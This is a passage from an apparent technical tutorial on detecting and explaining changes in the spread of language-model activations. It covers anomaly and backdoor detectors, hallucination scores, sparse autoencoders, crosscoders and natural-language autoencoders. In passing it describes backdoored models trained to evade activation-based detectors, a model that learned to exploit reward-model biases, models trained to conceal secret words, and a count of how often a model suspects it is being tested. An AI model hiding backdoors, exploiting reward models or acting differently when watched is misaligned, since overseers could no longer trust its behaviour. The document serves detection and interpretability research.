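Quantum entropy did best on both models. In Mistral it also beat the likelihood ratio, which would be the better score if the distributions were normal and known exactly. The likelihood ratio probably did worse there because it inverts two covariance matrices estimated from small samples.

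No score worked in every case. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC for Llama was 0.89 or higher on every type of arithmetic but only 0.494 on city populations and 0.528 on sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rules for both. For Mistral, the average was 0.909 on city populations and 0.488 on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

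They also found a close link between detection and the distance between the class means. For each model, subject and layer they computed

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of both classes together. No detector did well when this was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With equally large classes, 0.1 means that the gap between the means accounts for only 2.5% of the total variance.

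These scores use the covariance matrix, but their success here is poor evidence of a change in spread. A displaced mean increases the Mahalanobis distance directly. It also adds variance to a mixture of displaced and normal activations, so the quantum entropy score puts more weight on the direction of the displacement. Giving both classes the same mean before scoring them would show how much a change in spread contributes on its own.

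The scores may also detect the type of character named in the prompt rather than the use of a faulty rule. In Mistral, the quantum entropy score reached 0.926 even on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer. The model could still have used the rule on those questions, so this result does not show which of the two the score detects. Detection by Mahalanobis distance was easier on most subjects in an earlier version with only two names, Alice and Bob, which suggests that the method detected the names themselves.

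Some later detectors combine these scores, while others don't use activations at all. *DUP* (2025) sums a Mahalanobis distance and a spectral score over several layers to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that all activation-based detectors are vulnerable to inputs crafted to cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal.

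Their alternative makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. It records each copy's loss on a new input, taking the original model's prediction as the correct answer, and its loss on each of a set of trusted inputs. If the model uses the same mechanisms for the new input as for the trusted ones, the alterations should affect both similarly, and their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The method flags the new input as anomalous if the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted inputs is low. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of backdoor they tested in language models, including models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

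This result is much stronger than those for the quirky models, but it is on a different task. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on anomalies other than backdoors as preliminary. Their method also takes more compute, since it runs every input through many copies of the model, and it does not identify which directions in the activations changed.

### The spread of several answers

A single question can have a covariance if the model answers it several times. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, used this to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Their idea is that a model that knows the answer will give similar answers each time, while one that is guessing will give different ones. They sampled K = 10 answers to each question, took the middle layer's activation at the last token of each answer, and computed

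$$\text{EigenScore}=\frac1K\log\det\big(Z^\top JZ+\varepsilon I\big), \qquad \varepsilon=0.001 .$$

The columns of Z are the ten activations, and J subtracts from each activation the average of its own coordinates. The K by K matrix ZᵀJZ contains the dot products between the answers' centered activations. For two activations of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.99 gives eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01 and a score of −1.91, while a similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 and a score of −0.14.

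Chen and colleagues call this matrix a covariance matrix, but J does not subtract the average answer, so the matrix also reflects what all the answers share. The score also depends on the norm of the activations. Doubling every activation raises the score by up to log 4, or 1.39, even though the answers agree as much as before. Questions whose answers have activations with larger norms may therefore look more uncertain.

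In LLaMA 7B, EigenScore detected wrong answers to questions about a conversation (the CoQA dataset) with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.748 for a measure of word overlap between the answers and 0.641 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, EigenScore reached 0.827 and perplexity 0.836. EigenScore's performance improved with more answers per question, up to about 15, and dropped sharply at sampling temperatures above 1, where answers vary even if the model knows the right one. A model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a low score, and no measure of spread can detect the mistake. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping extreme coordinates, which raised the AUROC on CoQA from 0.793 to 0.804.

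Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, replaced the determinant with the effective rank. With singular values σᵢ of the matrix of activations,

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 1 if all activations point the same way and K if K activations of equal length are perpendicular. For the two pairs above it is 1.28 and 1.93. Because the pᵢ sum to 1, doubling every activation does not change it. This invariance made little difference in practice. In Llama 2 7B, the average AUROC over four datasets was 0.764 with the effective rank and 0.762 with EigenScore, and the gap was at most 0.006 in the other two models. Wang and colleagues count the effective rank as best in 8 of 12 comparisons, but the margins are too small to prefer it on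 accuracy alone.

Evidence also suggests that hallucination mainly shifts the mean. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models prewritten true and false answers and trained classifiers on the last token's activation. Projecting onto δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and a well-regularised linear classifier on all coordinates reached 0.952. A small neural network did no better than the linear classifier, with a difference of at most 0.002 in every combination of model and dataset.

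They also report that deleting the direction of δ reduces detection to chance, at 0.499. The LEACE theorem predicts this for any linear classifier when the class means are equal, so the classes could still differ in other ways. The neural network did no better than the linear classifier, which is better evidence that nothing else distinguishes the classes, although the linear classifier's score of 0.952 left little room for improvement.

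The covariance still matters for choosing the weights. Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage reached an AUROC of 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ alone and the best linear classifier. Whitening the activations before training that best classifier lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, because whitening amplifies the noise in low-variance directions.

EigenScore reached only 0.565 in this setting, but this was not a fair test because EigenScore measures how much a model's own answers vary, and the task was to judge answers that someone else had written. The mean shift did not carry over to the model's own answers. In a small test with 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5 7B, the direction found on the prewritten answers gave an AUROC of 0.477, and its cosine similarity with the mean difference for the generated answers was −0.095.

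## Explaining the change by features and subpopulations

After finding a direction along which B varies more than A, an analyst needs to explain the extra variance. The simplest explanation is that B contains two kinds of input whose activations moved in different ways. If the analyst finds no such split, they can check which SAE features account for the change.

### A mixture of subgroups

Suppose that the inputs in B fall into groups, and that group g has share π_g, mean μ_g and covariance matrix Σ_g. Each deviation from the overall mean splits into two parts:

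$$x-\mu_B = (x-\mu_g) + (\mu_g-\mu_B).$$

Multiply this by its own transpose and average within the group. The mixed products vanish, because deviations from the group's own mean average to zero. Averaging over the groups then gives the law of total covariance:

$$\Sigma_B = \sum_g \pi_g\,\Sigma_g \;+\; \sum_g \pi_g\,(\mu_g-\mu_B)(\mu_g-\mu_B)^\top .$$

The total spread is the average spread within groups plus the spread of the group means. When the group means move apart, the covariance matrix changes even if the spread within each group stays the same.

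For example, suppose the projections onto some direction are normally distributed in A, with mean 0 and variance 1. In B, half of the projections shift by +2 and the other half by −2. The mean is still 0, but the variance is 1 + 4 = 5.

The kurtosis can often distinguish this from a single group that spread out, which the variance alone cannot do. The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it is 3 for every normal distribution, however wide.

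| Projections in B | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal group that spread out | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Half moved by +2, half by −2 | 0 | 5 | 1.72 |
| Half moved by +1, half by −1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10% moved by +4.5, 90% by −0.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 5.45 |
| Half kept their variance of 1, half have variance 9 | 0 | 5 | 4.92 |

A kurtosis well below 3 suggests two groups of similar size. A high kurtosis is ambiguous, because both a small group far from the rest and uneven scaling produce it. When the smaller of two groups has a share of about 21%, the kurtosis is 3, as it is for a Gaussian, so a histogram is worth looking at too.

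For normal data, the standard error of the kurtosis is about √(24/n), which is 0.49 with 100 prompts and 0.15 with 1,000. A hundred prompts are enough to detect the split by ±2, but the split by ±1 needs about 400. A split is harder to detect if the direction is inaccurate. At 60 degrees from the line joining the groups, a split by ±2 looks like one by ±1.

### Finding the property that divides the prompts

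The quickest way to see what divides the prompts is to sort them by their projection and read those at both ends. It is best to shuffle these with some from the middle first, so that the reader does not know where each came from. If the two ends contain different kinds of prompt, B is probably a mixture. If the ends look alike but differ from the middle, some property of the prompts increases the spread.

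Regression is a systematic way to find groups of prompts that moved in different directions. It predicts zᵢ, the centred projection of prompt i, from properties such as topic, language, format and length. In the split by ±2, group membership accounts for 80% of the variance of z.

The average of zᵢ² is the variance, so regressing the squares shows which prompts contribute most to it. The regression would miss the split by ±2, because the squares average 5 in both groups, but it is useful when only some prompts moved. Suppose half of the prompts are legal questions, which move by +2 or −2 equally often for some unknown reason, while the rest don't move. The squares then average 5 for legal questions and 1 for the others. Whether a prompt is a legal question accounts for only 29% of the variance in the squares, because they vary a lot within each group, so the difference between the two averages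 is more informative than the share of variance explained.

The analyst should run the same regressions on A, because a property that predicts the projections equally well there does not explain a change. An analyst who tries many properties should also confirm the best ones on new prompts.

The groups must be defined from the inputs, not from the projections, because projections can be split into convincing groups even when no subpopulations exist. For example, cutting any normal distribution at its mean produces two halves whose means are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the difference between those means accounts for 64% of the variance. A clustering algorithm can produce equally convincing groups from such data.

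If a property divides the prompts into groups that shift differently, the analyst can compute each group's mean difference, +2 or −2 in the example, and match it to features. Repeating the covariance test within each group shows whether any change in covariance remains unexplained.

### The covariance difference as a sum over pairs of features

An activation equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error:

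$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x),$$

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. Let C_ij be the covariance between the strengths of features i and j, cᵢ the vector of covariances between feature i and the coordinates of the error, and Σ_e the covariance matrix of the error. With Δ for the value in B minus the value in A,

$$\Delta\Sigma = \sum_{i,j}\Delta C_{ij}\,d_i d_j^\top + \sum_i\big(d_i\,\Delta c_i^\top+\Delta c_i\,d_i^\top\big) + \Delta\Sigma_e .$$

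This equation is exact for any SAE because the error includes everything the features don't capture. The terms with i = j describe features whose strength became more or less variable. The other terms describe pairs of features that began or stopped firing together.

Suppose two features each fire on 20% of inputs with strength 1, and their decoder directions both have a dot product of 0.5 with the direction v. Each feature has variance 0.16. If they fire independently, together they contribute 0.08 to the variance along v. If they always fire together, they contribute 0.16. The contribution doubles although neither feature fires more often or more strongly.

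With 65,536 features there are about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to inspect. Along a single direction, the sum can be rearranged to give one number per feature:

$$v^\top\Sigma\,v = \sum_i (v^\top d_i)\,\mathrm{cov}\big(f_i,\;v^\top x\big) + \mathrm{cov}\big(v^\top e,\;v^\top x\big).$$

An analyst can compute each term in both conditions, rank the features by the change, and examine pairs only among the top few dozen. Any report of the result should include the last term, which measures how much of the change the SAE leaves unexplained.

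### Encoding each activation before averaging

As with the mean difference, the analyst should encode each activation first and average afterwards. Suppose a feature equals the centred projection z where that is positive and zero elsewhere (a ReLU with no threshold). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

If σ doubles from 1 to 2, the feature's average rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The average activation has z = 0 in both conditions, so encoding it gives 0 both times.

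Most SAE features have a threshold, which makes them more sensitive to spread. If z is normally distributed with mean 0, a feature that fires only when z exceeds 2 is active on 2.3% of inputs when σ = 1 and 15.9% when σ = 2.

A rise in one feature's average could come from a larger spread or a shift of the mean. The opposite feature, which fires for negative z, distinguishes the two because its average also rises if the spread grew, but falls if the mean moved up. Converting the averages back into an activation loses this information, because the decoder adds 0.40 times v for one feature and subtracts 0.40 times v for the other. The feature averages therefore have to be compared before decoding.

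An SAE trained on averaged activations avoids the mismatch between training data and input when it is applied to averages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B trained on the average activation over each conversation turn. On a turn that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, its most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. A judge model preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it identified the right turn among ten candidates only 74% of the time using these features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. Such an SAE can help explain how turns differ from each other, but not how tokens vary within a turn, because averaging removes that variation from its input.

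### What a sparse dictionary misses

SAE training favours changes that are concentrated in a few directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed a simple model in which an activation is the sum of a fixed cue and diffuse variation:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait" in a reasoning text, and g is normally distributed over m other directions with a total variance of 1. They gave the SAE a perfect dictionary with one feature per direction, so only the sparsity penalty λ could cause losses. The penalty reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets smaller ones to zero. The expected squared length that survives from the diffuse part is at most

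$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the code keeps 15% of the diffuse part's squared length if m is 100, and less than 0.01% if m is 1,600. It keeps 81% for a cue of length 1, whatever m is.

So if the variance of B grows a little in each of a thousand directions, most of that growth will end up in the error terms of the decomposition. The model leaves out how real SAEs learn their dictionaries, and Ma and colleagues use it mainly to motivate their experiments.

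Those experiments tested the top 100 features that were more active on reasoning texts than on other texts, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words associated with a feature into texts without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features. A language model then constructed counterexamples for the remaining features, and none of these features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. An analyst who names a feature as the cause of a change should try the same test, because the feature may respond only to a word that is more common in B.

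The features also depend on the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many recurred nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. If features recur independently, two features chosen at random would both recur only about 56% of the time.

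The unstable features mattered less for reconstruction and often responded to word fragments or punctuation, but together they spanned much the same subspace for every seed. Reporting the subspace spanned by the features that explain a change is therefore safer than relying on a single feature. It is also safer to check important features against a second SAE.

A change in one multi-dimensional concept could be spread over many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. If the circle grew, every arc's feature would change slightly and none would stand out. In one simulation, a single common multi-dimensional concept took up so many features that an SAE with 100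 million of them represented only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs divide up concepts this way in real models. Their SAEs did not divide up shapes that also varied in radius, and such shapes may be more realistic.

An SAE trained only on A can also lack features for whatever is new in B. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. An SAE trained on this model's activations on generic text had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the common idea behind them. A larger reconstruction error in B than in A is a warning sign of such gaps. The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on equal amounts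 of data from both conditions.

### Difference SAEs and crosscoders

With paired data, a difference SAE can be trained on Δᵢ, the difference between item i's activations in the two conditions, such as those of a base model and its chat version on the same text. In the earlier example, half of the items move by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3), so the mean difference is (1, 0). A difference SAE can put (1, 0) into its bias and learn (0, 1) and (0, −1) as two features, each active on one half of the items. Reading the items that activate each feature may then reveal what distinguishes the two groups.

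Features of the differences do not fully determine the change in the covariance matrix, which also depends on how the differences correlate with the items' starting activations.

A crosscoder takes both activations of an item and describes them with one set of feature strengths but two decoders:

$$\hat a = b_A + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^A, \qquad \hat b = b_B + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^B .$$

If a feature contributes twice as strongly in B, its decoder vector for B is twice as long, and its contribution to the variance is four times as large. If the feature's direction differs between A and B, its two decoder vectors point in different directions. If a feature exists only in B, its decoder vector for A should have length zero.

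The reverse inference is unsafe. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the usual sparsity penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to B. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the two decoder lengths. Suppose the feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length c in A. The best decoder length m for A minimises

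$$(c-m)^2+\lambda m,$$

which gives m = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, any contribution up to 0.1 disappears from the decoder for A and ends up in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the other case, latent decoupling, other features of the crosscoder reconstruct the same concept in A.

Latent scaling tests whether a feature is really specific to B. It finds the multiple of the feature's contribution f_j d_j^B that best fits the reconstruction error in A, then does the same for B. The ratio of A's multiple to B's should be near zero if the feature is specific to B. A second ratio, computed on the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects decoupling. In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed the test. A version that keeps a fixed number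 of the strongest features per batch, with no penalty on decoder length, had far fewer false chat-only features.

Exclusive features can also result from a change in when a feature fires. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from a common pool of features. Some of these features rarely fired on the same inputs in both models. A crosscoder has one strength per feature and input, so it represented each of them as two exclusive features, one per model. In real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use, and making their sparsity penalty much lower, made the exclusive features easier to interpret.

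### Bilinear autoencoders

Ordinary SAEs, difference SAEs and crosscoders all reconstruct vectors, so the analyst has to compute variances and correlations afterwards. A bilinear autoencoder instead reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, whose entry in row j and column k is x_j x_k. The average of this matrix over a condition is the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean activation in that condition.

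Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, gave each dictionary element the form of a symmetric matrix Wᵢ. Its activation and the reconstruction are

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\,x, \qquad \widehat{xx^\top} = \sum_i z_i W_i .$$

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction, relative to the squared size of xxᵀ, plus a penalty on elements that respond evenly to all inputs. At d = 1,024 the table has about a million entries, but the error can be computed without it:

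$$\Big\lVert \widehat{xx^\top}-xx^\top\Big\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \operatorname{tr}(W_iW_j) - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \lVert x\rVert^4 .$$

The simplest element, W = wwᵀ, has activation (wᵀx)², which is large when x lies far from zero along w, on either side. Sums of such elements are large for points outside an ellipsoid, and differences are large for points far from zero along one direction but not another. The next table gives the average activation of four elements on the centred square.

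| Element W | Activation | Baseline | Variance of second coordinate 4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0; 0, 1] | x₂² | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| [1, 0; 0, 1] | x₁² + x₂² | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| [1, 0; 0, −1] | x₁² − x₂² | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| [0, ½; ½, 0] | x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last element detects a change of correlation that leaves every variance untouched. In general, if both conditions are centred on their own means,

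$$\bar z_{i,B}-\bar z_{i,A} = \operatorname{tr}\big(W_i\,\Delta\Sigma\big).$$

Each element thus measures one component of the covariance difference. Encoding the average of xxᵀ gives the same result as averaging the encodings. Dooms and colleagues did not compare two conditions, so this use still needs testing.

They trained three versions on Qwen3.5 0.8B. The atomic version allows only one squared projection per element, the composite version a few, and the quadratic version any number. In every layer tested, the atomic version had the highest reconstruction error and the quadratic version the lowest. After a correction for the different targets, the error was also lower than an ordinary SAE's for most layers and versions. Five dimensions captured most composite elements well, while the quadratic ones were spread over many dimensions and harder to interpret. One composite element responded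 positively to "for example" and "for instance" and negatively to other uses of "for".

Individual elements were no more reproducible than SAE features. They agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, although the space the elements covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet removed elements from a running model to see whether its behaviour changes.

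The method cannot distinguish x from −x, because both have the same table of products. In the split by ±2, an element along the right direction would detect the rise in variance but respond equally to both groups. Without centring, it would also miss a translation that moved the mean from −1 to +1. An analyst who finds a change this way should check the signed projections to see which inputs lie on which side.

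### Describing a change in words

Some recent tools translate activations into text, which could save the work of interpreting features one at a time. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has two language models: the verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, and a second model that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations it receives. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on tasks with known answers.

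Neither an NLA nor an activation oracle can show a change of norm, because an NLA scales each activation to length 1 and an activation oracle rescales every vector to match the norm of its own activations. A description of one activation also can't show that a condition became more variable, because a single vector has no spread.

Both tools also accept differences between activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on word analogies in four models, using activations added and subtracted in the pattern king − man + woman. The expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word appeared in almost none. When given the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, NLAs also recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one. They did worse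 than the best existing methods at detecting models trained on harmful advice.

These results make it reasonable to try an NLA on a direction of increased variance. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so the analyst should describe both v and −v. Rescaling can also make noise look meaningful. With 1,000 activations per condition in 50 dimensions, each with variance 1, sampling error alone gives δ a length of about 0.3. The tool scales this noise up to full size and produces a fluent description of it. Differences between randomly shuffled groups provide a control.

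Fluency is poor evidence that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has described an activation accurately. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in NLA descriptions against the source text. In the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, 76% to 93% of claims were false or had no support in the text, although a judge model could still use the descriptions to answer most questions about the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions with one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

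Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the training objective that resembles the failure of the mean difference. If many activations fit a description t, and their average is μ(t), the lowest expected error of any reconstruction is

$$2-2\,\lVert\mu(t)\rVert,$$

with all vectors scaled to length 1. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. A description that narrows this to "right or left" is informative, but the average of the two is still zero and the error stays at 2, so training gives no reward for it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help to remove noise from the activation, and this reward does depend on the whole distribution. It reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% in Gemma 3 12B, and by 8 to 12 points in two other models, with similar usefulness. The distribution in question is that of the activations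 compatible with one description, however, and Flow-NLA still describes one activation at a time.

Newer natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles read several vectors at once. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave an NLA the activations from 28 layers at one token, together with a weighted average over earlier tokens. They also tried plain averages over up to 256 tokens. Averaging helped with invented facts, which leave a trace throughout the passage, but it diluted the signal from a secret word that was visible at only a few tokens. Averaging over prompts whose activations moved by +2 and −2 would cancel the signal completely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also uses several layers and token positions, and warns that an oracle can seem to read a model's internal state when it is only reconstructing the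 surrounding text.

During text-prediction training, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues receive up to 20 activations, all from consecutive tokens of one text. An analyst could give an oracle one activation from each of 20 prompts and ask how the activations differ, but that training does not teach it to answer such questions correctly.

For now, it is sounder to describe many activations separately and count the themes in each condition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. They recommend such counts only for comparing conditions, and they trust broad themes that recur at several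 tokens more than specific details. Counting how often two themes occur together would extend the method to changes of correlation, which separate counts, like feature averages, can miss.

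## Testing by intervention whether the change affects behaviour

Features and subgroups can explain what changed in the activations, but the change may not affect the model's behaviour. The direct test is to give activations from A the mean, spread or length of activations from B, run the rest of the model on them, and see whether it starts to behave as it does in B.

### How a change of spread can fail to reach the output

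Suppose that the output depends only on a score wᵀx, where the activation x has mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean score is wᵀμ, which does not depend on Σ. The variance of the score is wᵀΣw, so a change of spread confined to directions perpendicular to w has no effect. The effect of a change along w depends on where the mean score lies relative to the decision threshold. If the model refuses whenever the score is above zero, and the scores are normally distributed with mean −1, doubling their standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the refusal rate from 16% to 31%. If the mean is 0, the same change leaves the rate at 50%.

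Later layers can also weaken or redirect a change. Yang and Song (2026) studied attention sinks in *Before Attention Sinks Form*. These are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. They took all of a prompt's token activations at one layer, subtracted the average over tokens, and edited only the singular values of the resulting matrix. This changes how much the tokens vary along each principal axis, but not the average, the axes or the total variance. The layer had already computed its attention, so any effect on attention had to arise in later layers.

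Edits in a learned direction weakened later attention sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 (p = 0.03 for both) and strengthened them in GPT-OSS (p = 0.05), compared with random edits of the same size. So changing the spread of activations can alter later computation even if the mean stays fixed. However, this is the spread across the tokens of one prompt, and the experiment measured the effect on attention rather than behaviour.

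The effect also depended on the layer. When Yang and Song made the edit at an earlier layer in Qwen2.5, it kept its size through the later layers, but only about 24% of the intended change to the singular values remained. In GPT-OSS, nearly all of that change remained, but the displacement as a whole had rotated and affected attention much less. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about other layers.

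### Transferring one property at a time

The test takes activations from condition A at one layer and token position, edits them, and records the model's answers. The table lists the basic edits. T is a matrix that maps activations with covariance Σ_A to activations with covariance Σ_B, and r is the median norm in each condition.

| What the edit transfers | Edited activation |
|---|---|
| Mean | x + δ |
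| Covariance | μ_A + T(x − μ_A) |
| Mean and covariance | μ_B + T(x − μ_A) |
| Norm | (r_B / r_A) x |

These edits overlap, because transferring the mean or the covariance usually changes the lengths of the activations too, and scaling changes both the mean and the covariance. A full factorial design with eight runs separates them better. Each run either transfers the mean or leaves it alone, does the same for the covariance, and rescales each edited activation either to its original length or to a length typical of B. If the spread of lengths also changed, an activation at a given percentile of length in A should instead get the length at the same percentile in B. Rescaling slightly changes the mean and covariance, so the analyst should recompute both after each edit.

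All combinations of edits need to be tested because their effects may not be additive. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts without an edit, 30% with the mean of B, 12% with B's covariance and 50% with both. Changing the covariance adds 2 percentage points on its own but 20 once the mean has moved, so an analyst who tested it only on its own would conclude that it hardly matters.

If the model refuses 60% of prompts in condition B itself, the combined edit accounts for 40 of the 50 points between the conditions. The other 10 points may come from other layers or tokens, or from properties that a mean and covariance cannot describe. With paired data, replacing each aᵢ with its counterpart bᵢ is a useful reference because it transfers everything at that layer and position. If this replacement has no effect, the analyst should look elsewhere in the network.

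Giving activations from condition A the covariance of condition B tests whether the change in covariance is enough to produce the behaviour. The reverse intervention, restoring A's covariance in condition B, tests whether the behaviour depends on that change.

Every run needs a measure of fluency, such as perplexity, and preferably a test of general ability, because an edit that turns the output into nonsense will also reduce toxicity, sycophancy and most other things a judge can score.

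### The moment-matching map

Let W be the matrix of an affine edit that moves the mean from μ_A to μ_B. The average squared distance by which it moves an activation is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big[(W-I)\,\Sigma_A\,(W-I)^\top\big].$$

If only the means have to match, W = I makes the second term zero, and the best edit is a plain translation. Matching the covariance as well requires

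$$W\Sigma_A W^\top = \Sigma_B .$$

Many matrices satisfy this, because rotating the whitened cloud before giving it the new covariance makes no difference to the result. The matrix that moves the activations least is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, by the same argument that gives the best rotation in orthogonal Procrustes. Call it T. Multiplying TΣ_A T = Σ_B by Σ_A^(1/2) on both sides gives

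$$\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\,T\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^2 = \Sigma_A^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}.$$

Taking the square root and removing the outer factors gives

$$T=\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}.$$

The average squared movement then equals the squared Fréchet distance between the conditions. If the activations in both conditions are normally distributed, the map turns one distribution into the other. Otherwise it matches only the mean and covariance.

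For a worked example in two dimensions, take

$$\Sigma_A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}4.25&2.5\\2.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The square root of Σ_A has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so the matrix in the middle of the formula and its square root are

$$\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}17&5\\5&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^2 .$$

Dividing out the outer factors gives

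$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An activation at (2, 1) relative to the mean moves to (2.5, 2), and one at (2, −1) moves to (1.5, 0). The two new points and their reflections through the mean have exactly the covariance matrix Σ_B.

The map is unstable where the baseline variance is small. Suppose an axis is uncorrelated with the others and has variance 0.0001 in A and 0.01 in B. T multiplies deviations from the mean along this axis by 10. Most activations from A are so close to the mean on this axis that they barely move, but an unusual prompt whose activation is 1 away from the mean ends up 10 away. If the baseline variance estimated from the sample is a quarter of the true value, that activation ends up 20 away.

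T can stretch any direction by at most the square root of the largest variance ratio. With 100 activations in 50 dimensions, chance alone can produce a ratio of 14, which gives a bound of 3.7 even though the correct map would change nothing. It is therefore best to fit T on a few dozen principal components of the pooled, centred data and leave the other directions unchanged. Shrinking both covariance matrices also makes T more stable, but it can understate real changes. In the example, adding 0.01 to both variances reduces the stretch factor to 1.4 for both the true and the underestimated variance, far below the real change.

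T also cannot reproduce a rotation. The quarter turn of the square about its mean leaves the covariance unchanged (Σ_A = Σ_B), so T is the identity. T does not transfer clusters or extreme values either. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) used the same map to predict how the cloud of activations changes from one layer to the next, and the map accounted for only 39% of the movement at the exit of Pythia 160M.

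### Covariance matching in language models

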